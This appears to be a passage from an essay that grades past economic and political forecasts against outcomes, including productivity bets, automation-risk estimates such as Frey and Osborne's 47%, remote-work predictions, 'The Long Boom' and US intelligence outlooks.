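Productivity, the output of an hour's work, largely determines how fast living standards can rise. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, argued that digital technology was about to speed up productivity growth, partly on the basis of the growth in computing power. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University thought that the gains in output from great past inventions, such as electricity and indoor plumbing, could not be repeated. Gordon's *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) listed six "headwinds", among them ageing, debt and inequality, that were pulling long-run growth down to half or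 less of the 1.9% a year of 1860–2007.

Each side had a recent period to extend, and the American record shows how risky that is.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970, whole economy | 2.8% |
| 1995–2004 | Over 2.8% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to September 2026 | 2.2% |
| 1947 to September 2026 | 2.2% |

The first figure is from Gordon (2021), who notes that in 1970 people expected the rapid growth to continue, just as it was ending. The second is from Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), who calculate that the American economy would have been $4.2 trillion larger by the end of 2019 if the later boom had lasted. The last three are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and exclude farms and government.

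Gordon was closer to the truth about the 2010s, but Brynjolfsson has been closer since. The two have a $400 bet. According to McAfee's essay *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if private nonfarm productivity growth averages over 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. It has averaged 2.2% for nearly seven years, so he needs only about 1% a year from here, which would be even slower than in the 2010s. Revisions could still affect the result, since the Bureau has just raised its figure for 2024 from 3.0% to 3.2%, but Brynjolfsson is now the clear favourite.

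Gordon's forecast of overall growth also looks too low. Output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since he published it, but that period starts at the bottom of a slump. Measured from 2007, the last year of his own comparison, the rate is a little over 1.2%, which is still above half of 1.9%, or 0.95%.

Winning the bet would not show that Brynjolfsson and McAfee had the right explanation. According to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), Brynjolfsson's evidence includes his own study of customer service agents, whose productivity rose by as much as 34% when they used a language model. But in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They do expect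 a large effect later. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is more sceptical. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he cites a productivity measure that adjusts for how hard people and machines are worked, which grew by just 0.2% over the latest year. That measure is volatile, so one year of it is weak evidence.

The computing curve alone was never likely to predict national growth, because cheaper computing raises national output only in proportion to computing's share of the economy. If computing makes up 5% of output and its productivity grows ten percentage points a year faster than everything else, national growth rises by half a percentage point. Any larger gain has to come from other industries reorganising their work, and nobody has a curve for predicting that.

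### Does the mechanism help?

Farmer and Lafond argue that a forecaster can extend a technology's cost trend without knowing what drives it. Luu thinks Kurzweil failed because he looked at the shape of curves and ignored what produced them. On this evidence, they can both be right, because they are discussing different uses of a curve. Farmer and Lafond take the rate of change from past data, add no acceleration, and state the likely error. They also test only technologies with tracked data, nearly all of which were improving, so their results are weak evidence about technologies not yet on sale.

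Kurzweil assumed that progress would accelerate in both computing and lifespan, and people who knew the mechanisms could name a source of past progress that was about to run out in each. They were less able to say what might replace it. Knowing the mechanism can also mislead. Campbell and Laherrère knew far more about oilfields than most economists did, but they misjudged what drillers would do at $100 a barrel. Specialists also did poorly on nuclear power, where forecasts of American costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades. Past costs, which mostly rose, were a better guide.

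Splitting a cost into its parts is an easier way to find a limit than understanding the whole technology. Baumgärtner and Farmer do this for renewable power. Since 1990, the cost of solar modules and the cost of everything else in a solar plant have both fallen by about 12% a year, so the total can keep falling for some time. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. The total for wind therefore cannot drop below about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines get. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and solar power about $8.

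## Forecasts about work compared with employment data

Productivity growth, the subject of Brynjolfsson and Gordon's bet, also lets employers produce the same amount with fewer hours of work. The gloomiest popular forecasts of the period predicted that too little new work would appear to replace the work taken over by machines.

### Rifkin's shrinking workforce

Jeremy Rifkin, an American activist who writes about economics and technology, gave the best-known warning in *The End of Work* (1995). He argued that employers would need ever fewer people to produce the world's goods and services. In the past, factories had hired farmhands replaced by tractors, and offices and shops had grown as machines replaced factory workers. Rifkin thought this pattern had ended because computers were entering farms, factories and offices at the same time. He expected growth only in knowledge work, which would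 employ a small elite of scientists, programmers, consultants and similar professionals. He estimated that machines could take over more than 90 million jobs in an American labour force of 124 million, or about 73%. He also expected mass employment by businesses to disappear from nearly all industrial countries in less than a century.

The book came out during a weak recovery, but American employers added more than 14 million jobs between 1995 and 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) reports 170.0 million jobs in 2024, including self-employment, and projects 175.2 million in 2034.

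A growing population would have added some jobs even if Rifkin had been right about machines, so the share of people in work is a fairer test than the number of jobs. About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job in 1995 and about 81% had one in 2024, though the share fell to 75% after the 2008 financial crisis. Across OECD countries, the share of people aged 15 to 64 with a job rose from roughly 64% to 70%. Worldwide, the share of people over 15 in work fell from about 62% to 58%, in the direction Rifkin predicted. Longer schooling and ageing explain most of that fall, and the number of people at work still grew by about a billion.

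Rifkin correctly forecast the decline in factory jobs. American manufacturers employed about 17 million people in 1995 and fewer than 13 million in 2024, although they produced more. He also foresaw that communities would want more care, but he expected people to provide it outside the market, in voluntary organisations that governments would support with taxes. Instead, employment in American health care and social assistance roughly doubled over the same period, from about 11 million to 22 million, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that sector to supply much of the job growth to 2034. Rifkin was partly right about the funding, since public money pays for a good deal of American health care, but the workers have ordinary jobs.

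He predicted that mass employment would end by late this century, so nobody can check that claim yet. But employment in the rich countries he wrote about has not declined in the thirty years since, which is long enough for a decline to show up.

### Seventy labels and a model

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) examined which existing American jobs computers and robots could take over, and estimated that 47% of employment was at high risk. Their estimate became one of the most quoted figures about automation.

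"The Future of Employment" (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, used a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks of each occupation and rates the skills it requires. The database had usable data on 702 occupations, which covered 97% of American employment. With a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if up-to-date equipment could perform all of its tasks, provided that enough data were available, and a 0 if not. Surgeons, clergy and fashion designers got a 0, while surveyors, cost estimators and judicial law clerks got a 1.

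To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, they chose nine ratings from the database that measure what they thought machines would find hardest. Three concern physical work: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces. Two concern creativity, namely originality and knowledge of fine arts. The other four concern dealing with people: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. A statistical model learned from the 70 labelled occupations how these ratings went together with the labels. It then gave every occupation a score *f*, which it converted into a probability *p* that machines could do the job:

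*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 0.85 gives 70%. Because the model fitted a smooth pattern, its probabilities could also depart from the researchers' labels. Surveyors, whom they had labelled 1, received a probability of only 38%, and economists, whom they had labelled 0, received 43%.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) sorted occupations into three groups by their estimated probability of computerisation. Occupations above 70% held 47% of American workers, those between 30% and 70% held 19%, and those below 30% held 33%. The 47% figure depends on the choice of 70% as the cutoff. Janitors, at 66%, fell just below it, and a 65% cutoff would have added more than two million of them to the high-risk group.

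Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. It averaged 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the researchers had labelled consistently, but it is no evidence that they were right about what machines could do, since a model trained on mistaken labels would learn to reproduce the mistakes.

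The time horizon was even less certain. The labelling question was about existing technology and included no date, so the model could not produce one. Frey and Osborne added their own estimate that machines might take over the high-risk occupations "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

### From "at risk" to "will be lost"

"The Future of Employment" states, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." It considers only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010. It leaves out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer replaces a worker with a machine that could do the job. The 47% figure is therefore an estimate of the share of jobs that machines could do, but newspapers, consultants and politicians often repeated it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear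 within 20 years. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a 2022 study of automation, described it as a forecast of "a 47-percent decline in the total number of jobs".

Frey and Osborne are partly to blame, because elsewhere in *The future of employment* they argue that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated" and that readers can treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the riskiest occupations automated relatively soon. They expected computers to replace most transport, logistics and office support workers in a first wave, and wrote that self-service machines had already largely replaced the work of cashiers. But the United States had about 3.6 million cashiers in 2018, roughly 100,000 more than ten years earlier. The abstract of the version published in an academic journal (Frey and Osborne, 2017) no longer gave a percentage.

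Other economists thought the figure was too high. *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, published in 2016, argued that rating whole occupations exaggerates the risk, because people in risky occupations often spend much of their time on tasks that are hard for machines. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another mostly advises clients. Using a survey of what individual workers do, the paper estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk. A later OECD estimate, also from survey data, was 14% on average across countries and 10% for the United States.

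Both lower estimates still relied on Frey and Osborne's judgments about occupations. The gap between 47% and 10% therefore mainly reflects disagreement about how much people with the same job title differ, and is little evidence of how good the machines would become. The lower figures are probably better estimates of how many people a given technology could replace outright. But neither approach could correct a mistake about what computers would learn to do.

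### What happened to the riskier jobs

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared its risk scores for 38 occupations in 2012 with employment growth up to 2019 in 21 countries. Employment grew by 6% on average in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half. Job growth was not slower in countries whose workers faced more risk or in countries that had installed more robots. The OECD suggests that automation raised productivity, which lowered prices and increased demand, so employers needed more workers even though each product took less labour.

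The 12-point gap between the two halves shows that the scores had some predictive value, but they were closely related to education. The riskier half of occupations employed 74% of workers with little schooling in 2012 and only 13% of the highly educated. Employment had been shifting towards educated workers for decades, so a forecaster who extended that trend without considering automation would probably have found a similar gap. The scores also failed badly at the top of the list, where food preparation assistants had the highest risk, at 50%, but were among the fastest-growing occupations.

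A 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics study looked at 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all American jobs. Earlier computers had little effect on ten of the occupations, including truck drivers and cleaners, so advanced robots and AI were the main technological threat to them. Employment in these ten grew by 13.9%. Older technology such as websites and office software had been changing the other 17, including cashiers and programmers, for years, and employment in them grew by only 2.7%.

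The bureau's job counts can be matched with the probabilities in Frey and Osborne's appendix. These ten occupations range from very high risk to very low.

| Occupation | Probability in the 2013 paper | Change in US jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Tax preparers | 99% | −10% |
| Cashiers | 97% | +3% |
| Paralegals | 94% | +14% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | +32% |
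| Computer programmers | 48% | −41% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | +49% |
| Reporters | 11% | −28% |
| Lawyers | 4% | +9% |

Telemarketing jobs declined, as the model predicted, but the bureau attributes most of the decline to caller ID and to registries that let people refuse sales calls. For programmers, it cites companies moving the work abroad. Reporters lost their jobs largely because readers and advertisers went online. In each case, much of the loss had causes other than automation, which the model could not account for because it was based on what machines can do.

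These tests have limits. The bureau's ten-year period began before the 2013 paper and ended only five years after it. Its 27 occupations were a biased sample of the jobs at risk, because they were the ones writers had found striking. But writers presumably chose the examples they thought most convincing, so the lack of any general decline is some evidence against the forecasts.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said the outlook for radiologists' jobs was quite negative over the next five to ten years. Software had become very good at reading medical images. The number of radiologists treating patients rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019, according to American Medical Association figures cited by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and hospitals still struggled to hire enough of them in 2025. Radiologists do many things besides reading images,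 and an ageing population needs more scans.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast of "a decade or two" runs to 2023 or 2033. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that between 2024 and 2034 jobs will fall by 3.9% in office support, 2.0% in sales and 1.1% in production. Frey and Osborne expected many of the early losses in these groups, so the direction fits, but the declines are far smaller than 47%, if that figure is read as the share of jobs lost. The projections may well be too mild, since the bureau expected programming jobs to fall by 3% between 2008 and 2018 and they fell by 41%.

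Frey and Osborne reassessed their own work in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), written after ChatGPT appeared. In 2013 they had thought that creative and social skills would protect workers for decades, partly because no chat program had passed for human. In 2023 they accepted that AI could do some of this work, especially when people interact through a screen, but they expected in-person meetings and physical work in messy surroundings to remain difficult to automate. They also thought that the AI of the time would mostly make it easier for less skilled people to produce text and images, increasing competition and lowering pay for professionals without necessarily eliminating their jobs.

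### Pew's divided experts

A year after the 47% figure appeared, the Pew Research Center invited technology experts to answer a question the paper had left open, whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), by Aaron Smith and Janna Anderson, reports that 48% of the nearly 1,900 respondents said yes and 52% said no. Pew called this a canvassing because it had not drawn a random sample, and it warned that the results described only the people who had answered.

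American employers had about 19 million more people on their payrolls in 2024 than in 2014, and the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job had risen from about 77% to 81%. The 52% were therefore right in the ordinary sense, but a strict test would require a count of the jobs automation destroyed and created, which nobody has. Employment could have grown for other reasons while automation removed more jobs than it added, although a large net loss would be hard to reconcile with such a high share of people in work.

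Respondents who answered no had different reasons. Some thought that technology always creates at least as many jobs as it destroys. Others doubted that machines would be good enough by 2025 to make much difference, a view that still allows for large job losses in 2035. Because the question covered only one date, the outcome doesn't reveal which group understood the labour market better. Any yes-or-no forecast about net jobs has this weakness, which matters more now that machines have improved.

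### Working from home

Forecasts about where people would work fared very differently. The American engineer Jack Nilles coined the word "telecommuting" in 1973, and Alvin Toffler imagined the home as an "electronic cottage" in 1980. By the 1990s, home computers and modems had made telecommuting practical for some office work. In 1993 the US Department of Transportation estimated that two million Americans already telecommuted and 7.5 to 15 million might by 2002.

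Whether that forecast held up depends on how telecommuting is defined. A government survey in May 2001 found that 19.8 million Americans regularly did some work at home, but about half of them were employees who took unpaid work home, and nearly a third were self-employed. Only about 3.4 million had a formal arrangement with their employer to be paid for the hours they worked at home. That group is the closest to what most people mean by telecommuting, and it was less than half of the department's low estimate.

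The share of Americans who worked mainly from home rose only from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.7% in 2019, according to census figures. Broadband, laptops and video calls improved greatly over those two decades, so technology was not the obstacle for most of that time. Office workers who stayed home while everyone else met in person missed the meetings, and managers who had never run a remote team had little reason to try. One firm or one employee could not easily change this alone.

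In the spring of 2020, the pandemic made millions of employers try remote work at once. The share of paid days that Americans worked at home rose from about 7% in 2019 to around 60% by May 2020. It fell as offices reopened, then levelled off at a little over a quarter from 2023 to 2025. Firms had bought equipment and learned how to manage people remotely, and many employees had found that they liked working from home. On the census measure, which counts only people who work mainly from home, the share of workers was 17.9% in 2021 and 13.3% in 2024.

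The forecasters of the 1990s were therefore right that office workers could do their jobs from home and that many eventually would. But their dates were about 20 years too early, which is too large an error to pass under any reasonable rule. Mullins's 30% allowance, for example, gives a 1993 forecast for 2002 less than three years of leeway. They were also wrong about the cause. They expected better and cheaper equipment to bring the change gradually, but if the trend from 2000 to 2019 had continued in a straight line, the share who worked mainly from home would have been a little over 6% in 2024, less than half the actual figure.

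Home working has also changed cities less than its early enthusiasts expected. Most people who work from home do so for only part of the week and still need to live within reach of an office. Americans drove slightly more miles in 2024 than in 2019. But about a fifth of American office space was empty in 2024, which hurt landlords.

Few people in the 1990s foresaw that remote work might make it harder to train beginners. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* cites an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to this difficulty. If they are right, some of the unemployment that people now blame on AI is a delayed effect of remote work.

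### White-collar hiring since 2023

The strongest recent claim that AI is already causing job losses comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Two dozen major companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

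Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment to the present. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the current total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Firms have mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissed people.

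The report's other main finding is that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at entry-level workers was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. This comparison is more useful than the 1.5 million figure because a general slowdown in hiring would have affected both groups. It is still not conclusive, because software, finance and other industries that use AI heavily also hired unusually freely in 2021, when interest rates were low.

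The 1.5 million figure depends on the path the researchers chose, and the last section gave several examples of how extending past trends can mislead. The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. White-collar employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, about a year after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates but only months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies had built AI into their work. Irwin and Brown note that the researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The report's subtitle, however, is worded as if AI were known to be reducing entry-level opportunities in office work.

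*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The paper compared workers within the same firm, which makes interest rates a less likely explanation, since a firm short of money should cut both exposed and unexposed jobs. The comparison does not rule out the New York Fed's explanation, because the jobs AI can help with are often ones people can do from home.

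Other researchers have found less evidence of an effect. McKinsey reports that work published in March 2026 by the AI company Anthropic found slower hiring of young people into some exposed roles but only limited effects on overall unemployment. McKinsey also reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear sign of AI's effects in the economy as a whole, though the lab considers the growing gap between younger and older graduates consistent with an early effect. AI has probably reduced hiring of young office workers in some occupations, but the evidence doesn't allow a confident estimate of how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to it.

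A large effect on beginners can be quite small for the labour market as a whole. The 1.5 million missing jobs are about 4.5% of the white-collar jobs that would exist if the earlier trend had continued, and less than 1% of all American jobs. The loss falls much more heavily on young graduates than on the workforce as a whole. In 2026, 63% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, managerial, business and financial occupations, compared with 17% of people their age without degrees, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

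Frey and Osborne concluded in 2013 that computers would mainly replace low-skilled, low-paid workers and that well-paid, educated people had the least to fear. Their paper put the risk of automation at 4% for writers and for software developers who build applications, 8% for graphic designers and 79% for truck drivers. Generative AI does much of the work in the first three occupations, and in the ADP data young software developers were among the hardest hit, with employment almost 20% below its late 2022 peak. Truck drivers still have their jobs. The forecast that AI would do office clerks' work looks better, and the paper was right that machine learning, trained on large amounts of data, would be the technology to watch. But it was largely wrong about who would be exposed, because it listed originality among the abilities hardest to automate.

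Frey and Osborne rated whether a machine could do every task in an occupation. In 2026, AI does part of a junior employee's work, a senior colleague does the rest, and the employer doesn't replace the junior who leaves. An occupation can lose its beginners this way long before a machine can do the whole job, and the people already in it may not notice for years.

These figures support Rifkin even less. He expected programmers and other professionals to be the small group that prospered while everyone else ran out of work. So far, professionals have had the weaker job market, and the rest of the economy, which he thought would shed workers, has supplied all the job growth since 2023. If AI later reduces total employment, his conclusion will have come true, but at least three decades after he thought the process had begun, and the losses will have started among the workers he thought were safest.

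## Forecasts about world politics and prosperity

Two years after Rifkin forecast the end of mass employment, Schwartz and Leyden took the opposite view of the same technologies in "The Long Boom". The article appeared in the July 1997 issue of *Wired*, which had "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world" on its cover. Schwartz, a consultant who helped companies plan with scenarios, and Leyden, an editor at the magazine, described the world up to 2020 as if it were history. In their story, new technologies raise productivity, governments open their markets, and the growing wealth makes countries more peaceful and democratic.

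Of the three forecasts on the cover, prosperity came closest to happening. Schwartz and Leyden expanded the article into a book in 1999 and put sustainable growth at 4% to 6% a year, according to a review by Knowledge at Wharton. World output grew by about 3% a year between 2000 and 2019 at market exchange rates, or by nearly 4% after adjusting for price differences between countries. The American economy grew by about 2% a year. The share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell from about 30% in the late 1990s to under 10%, mostly because of growth in Asia.

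The other two did much worse. In *The end of the Long Boom*, written for the *New Statesman*, Dunn (2022) checked the article's forecasts at the end of the 25 years they covered. Schwartz and Leyden forecast that electric cars would end the age of oil in 2008, but the oil price reached its record that year. They also wrongly forecast that Britain would join the euro in the early 2000s and that economic growth would make China democratic. Their claims about devices held up better. Intel built a chip with a billion transistors in 2005, five years earlier than they forecast.

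In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, the American academic Dave Karpf quotes several more forecasts from the article that have aged badly. They said that Russia would have the basis of a solid economy by about 2005, that American tax revenue would swell by 2000 and end the deficit, and that the government would encourage skilled immigrants. All three were right for a while. The federal budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001. Congress tripled the yearly limit on visas for skilled workers, then let it drop back in 2004. Russia's economy grew by about 7% a year until 2008. Schwartz and Leyden described the next few years quite well but assumed those conditions would continue for two decades.

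### Ten things that could go wrong

A sidebar to the article listed ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short. The list went viral in 2021 because it seemed to have predicted later events, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) confirmed that it was genuine.

| Spoiler | What happened | Did it come true? |
|---|---|---|
| A new cold war between China and the United States, close to a hot one | Tariffs from 2018, limits on chip exports, tension over Taiwan | Largely |
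| New technologies fail to raise productivity | American productivity growth slowed after 2004 and picked up after 2019 | Partly |
| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or a nationalist threat to Europe | Both, with a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | Yes |
| European integration stops | Britain left the EU in 2020, but 13 countries had joined since 2004 | Mostly no |
| Climate change disrupts food supplies and causes famines | Food prices spiked in 2008, 2011 and 2022, but war caused most famines | Partly |
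| Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | Terrorism rose after 2001, while crime fell in most rich countries | Partly |
| Pollution causes a surge in cancer that overwhelms hospitals | Cancer death rates fell, after allowing for ageing | No |
| Energy prices soar and alternatives fail to appear | Prices soared in 2008 and 2022, but solar and wind power grew fast | Partly |
| A plague kills 200 million people or more | COVID-19 killed perhaps 15 to 30 million | Partly |
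| A social and cultural backlash stops progress | Voters in many countries turned against immigration and free trade | Partly |

People who share the list of ten spoilers usually shorten it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. For example, "an uncontrollable plague" did happen, but the full version describes a plague that kills 200 million people, and that did not happen. Karpf writes that basically all ten spoilers came true, but that is fair only for the shortened versions. Of the full versions, two clearly came true and two clearly did not.

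The list was also easier to get right than the main story, because none of the ten spoilers had a date and most would have been partly true in almost any quarter-century. The energy spoiler is still coming true in part. Public Seminar (2026) says this year's American war against Iran exposed the fragility of an energy system based on fossil fuels. The spoilers about China and Russia are more impressive, because both contradicted the main story and what most of its readers expected in 1997.

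### Can a scenario be wrong?

Leyden thinks "The Long Boom" was mostly right. Karpf quotes a later essay in which Leyden says the broad story had played out by 2020. Leyden cites growth in internet users from 25 million to 4 billion, in China's annual output from under $1 trillion to $15 trillion, and in the Dow Jones share index from 5,000 to 30,000. He admits that he and Schwartz expected more progress on climate change, and people on Mars by 2020. He also says that all ten spoilers appeared in some form but did not stop the overall story. Leyden repeats the claim in *A Dozen Reasons to Read Peter Leyden at this Critical Juncture* as a reason to trust his next forecast. Schwartz still believed in the long boom in 2022, according to Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022).

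Leyden's figures for the internet and China are strong evidence. His figure for the Dow is weaker because it starts from 1995. The index passed 8,000 in the month the article came out, and from then to 2020 it rose a little under fourfold, compared with sixfold from 1995. None of his three figures measures freedom or the environment.

Leyden's treatment of the spoilers has a bigger problem. He and Schwartz offered them as events that could end the boom. If all ten happened, either the boom carried on and they were wrong about what endangered it, or the spoilers cut it short and their main forecast failed. Leyden could reasonably say that most of the spoilers arrived in mild forms and slowed the boom without ending it, but he claims more than that.

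Schwartz and Leyden called the article "a scenario, one possible future", and the reviewer for Knowledge at Wharton described the later book as a vision, not a book of predictions. Karpf counters that such a scenario is a prediction with a built-in excuse. An author who takes credit for what the article got right can't use the scenario label to excuse what it got wrong.

A scenario's claims about causes can also be tested, even if the whole story isn't treated as a forecast. "The Long Boom" assumes that open markets and new technology make countries freer. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, grew faster than almost anyone expected and had more internet users than any other country by 2008. Its government then became more repressive. Coates relied on much the same idea in expecting a new world middle class to bring stability and some forms of democracy. Karpf similarly finds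 the technologies in "The Long Boom" plausible but sees problems in its descriptions of how people will behave.

Leyden's sequel, *The Great Progression*, covers 2025 to 2050 and lists ten new spoilers. Karpf found that an early version, written before the 2022 midterm elections, said American politics had already turned towards progressives, but Donald Trump won the presidency again in 2024. In *The Great Progression*, according to an interview described by Socrates (2026), Leyden now calls Trump a wrecking ball who is clearing the way for the next coalition, an interpretation that seems compatible with almost any election result.

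### What American intelligence expected

The US National Intelligence Council published outlooks in 1997, 2000, 2004, 2008 and 2012, each looking 13 to 18 years ahead. The ten claims below come from two of them, *Global Trends 2015* (2000) and *Global Trends 2025* (2008).

| Claim | Report and page | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China's government loses much of its control over information by 2015 | 2015, pp. 32–33 | False |
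| China has the second-largest economy by 2025 | 2025, p. vii | True since 2010 |
| Groups based in the Middle East and Southwest Asia are the likeliest terrorist threat to the United States | 2015, p. 57 | True |
| A global pandemic could emerge | 2025, p. 75 | True (2020) |
| World oil demand passes 100 million barrels a day in 2015 | 2015, p. 28 | Near miss (about 95 million) |
| Energy prices do not rise substantially, after inflation | 2015, p. 28 | False for most of the period |
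| Ageing raises pension and health costs in rich countries | 2015, p. 8 | True |
| Most states are still democracies in 2015 | 2015, p. 40 | True (about 64%) |
| Democracy is likelier to slip back than to spread in a new wave | 2025, p. 87 | True |
| Russia cannot project significant conventional military power | 2015, p. 53 | False |

These claims cover the reports' main subjects and are not a random sample, so six out of ten is not a hit rate for the series. Some of the six were also easy to get right. A pandemic that "could" emerge would not count as a forecast under Mullins's rules, but the council described the danger well. It considered bird flu the most likely cause, named a coronavirus like SARS as another possibility, and pointed to places such as China where many people live close to animals. The claim about China's economy was so cautious that it came true 15 years before its deadline,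 and Mullins would mark it wrong because its date was too late.

The council was fairly confident in its forecasts about population and natural resources, where it was extending existing trends, and less so about economics, government and conflict (*Global Trends 2015*, p. 6). That confidence was only half right, since its energy forecasts were poor. It expected gas use to more than double by 2015, but the increase was under 50%. Oil cost over $100 a barrel for most of 2011 to 2014, nearly three times its 2000 price after inflation. Chinese demand, war in Iraq and the decisions of oil producers drove prices, while the amount of oil in the ground had little effect.

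The National Intelligence Council predicted who would carry out terrorist attacks better than how they would do it. In December 2000, it expected attacks on American infrastructure to come increasingly through computer networks instead of conventional weapons. Nine months later, al-Qaeda's hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The council's 2004 report was more accurate. It forecast that looser groups would replace al-Qaeda by 2020 and included a fictional scenario about a new caliphate. Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, declared a caliphate in 2014.

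The council's first report, *Global Trends 2010* (1997), was the boldest. In it, the council set out to describe the most likely future rather than a list of scenarios. It predicted that no global movement threatening American interests would emerge by 2010, although Osama bin Laden had declared war on the United States in 1996. It expected North Korea to be transformed within 15 years and military tension on the peninsula to disappear, at a time when famine made the regime look close to collapse. It correctly expected Saddam Hussein to be gone by 2010 but did not foresee that an American invasion would remove him.

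The council also forecast continued growth in East Asia. It reissued the report in November 1997 and wrote in a note that the year's events had supported its judgments. Thailand's currency had collapsed in July, and South Korea asked for an international bailout in November.

Three years later, the council reviewed this report in its next one (*Global Trends 2015*, pp. 6–8). It said it had tested the judgments over four years, though this mostly meant discussing them at briefings and conferences. It admitted that it had missed the financial crisis and underrated globalization, criminal and terrorist networks, and biotechnology. It did not mention its forecast about North Korea. By 2008 it was describing its work more as an account of the factors likely to shape events than as a prediction. This made the later reports harder to fault and to learn from.

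### Two theories of the world after the Cold War

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) that liberal democracy had no serious rival left as an idea of how to organise a modern society. He expected wars and crises to continue, but he did not expect a better system to emerge. If he was right, democracy should have kept spreading in the long run, or at least held its ground, and no other system should have attracted many imitators.

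Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, counted about two-fifths of countries as electoral democracies in 1989 and more than three-fifths in 2000. The share then stopped rising. By Freedom House's ratings, more countries have lost freedom than gained it in every year since 2006. V-Dem, a Swedish research project that measures democracy differently, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first autocratic majority in about twenty years. If the book is read as a forecast of steady progress, it held up for a little over ten years but not for the following twenty.

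Fukuyama has replied that a bad decade or two does not refute him, because nobody has proposed a more attractive alternative. In 2014 he wrote that China's mixture of one-party rule and markets was the only plausible competitor, and he doubted it would last. He conceded that he had underestimated how hard it is to build a competent state and how easily an established democracy can decay. In 2022 he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's harsh pandemic lockdowns as examples of the mistakes rulers make when nobody can stop them.

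Fukuyama has a point that liberal democracy lacks a serious ideological rival. Most autocrats still hold elections of some kind and claim to rule for the people, and few protest movements have demanded a Chinese system. But his theory sets no date, so no number of bad decades could disprove it. Democracies can also weaken without a rival ideology, as in Hungary and Turkey, where elected leaders dismantled the checks on their own power while still calling themselves democrats.

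Samuel Huntington, who had taught Fukuyama at Harvard, expected the opposite. In *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order* (1996), he divided the world into about eight civilisations, mostly by religion, and argued that the most dangerous conflicts would be between them. Many readers thought the attacks of September 2001 had proved him right. Huntington was more careful. He said that bin Laden wanted a clash of civilisations and that the American government's first task was to prevent one.

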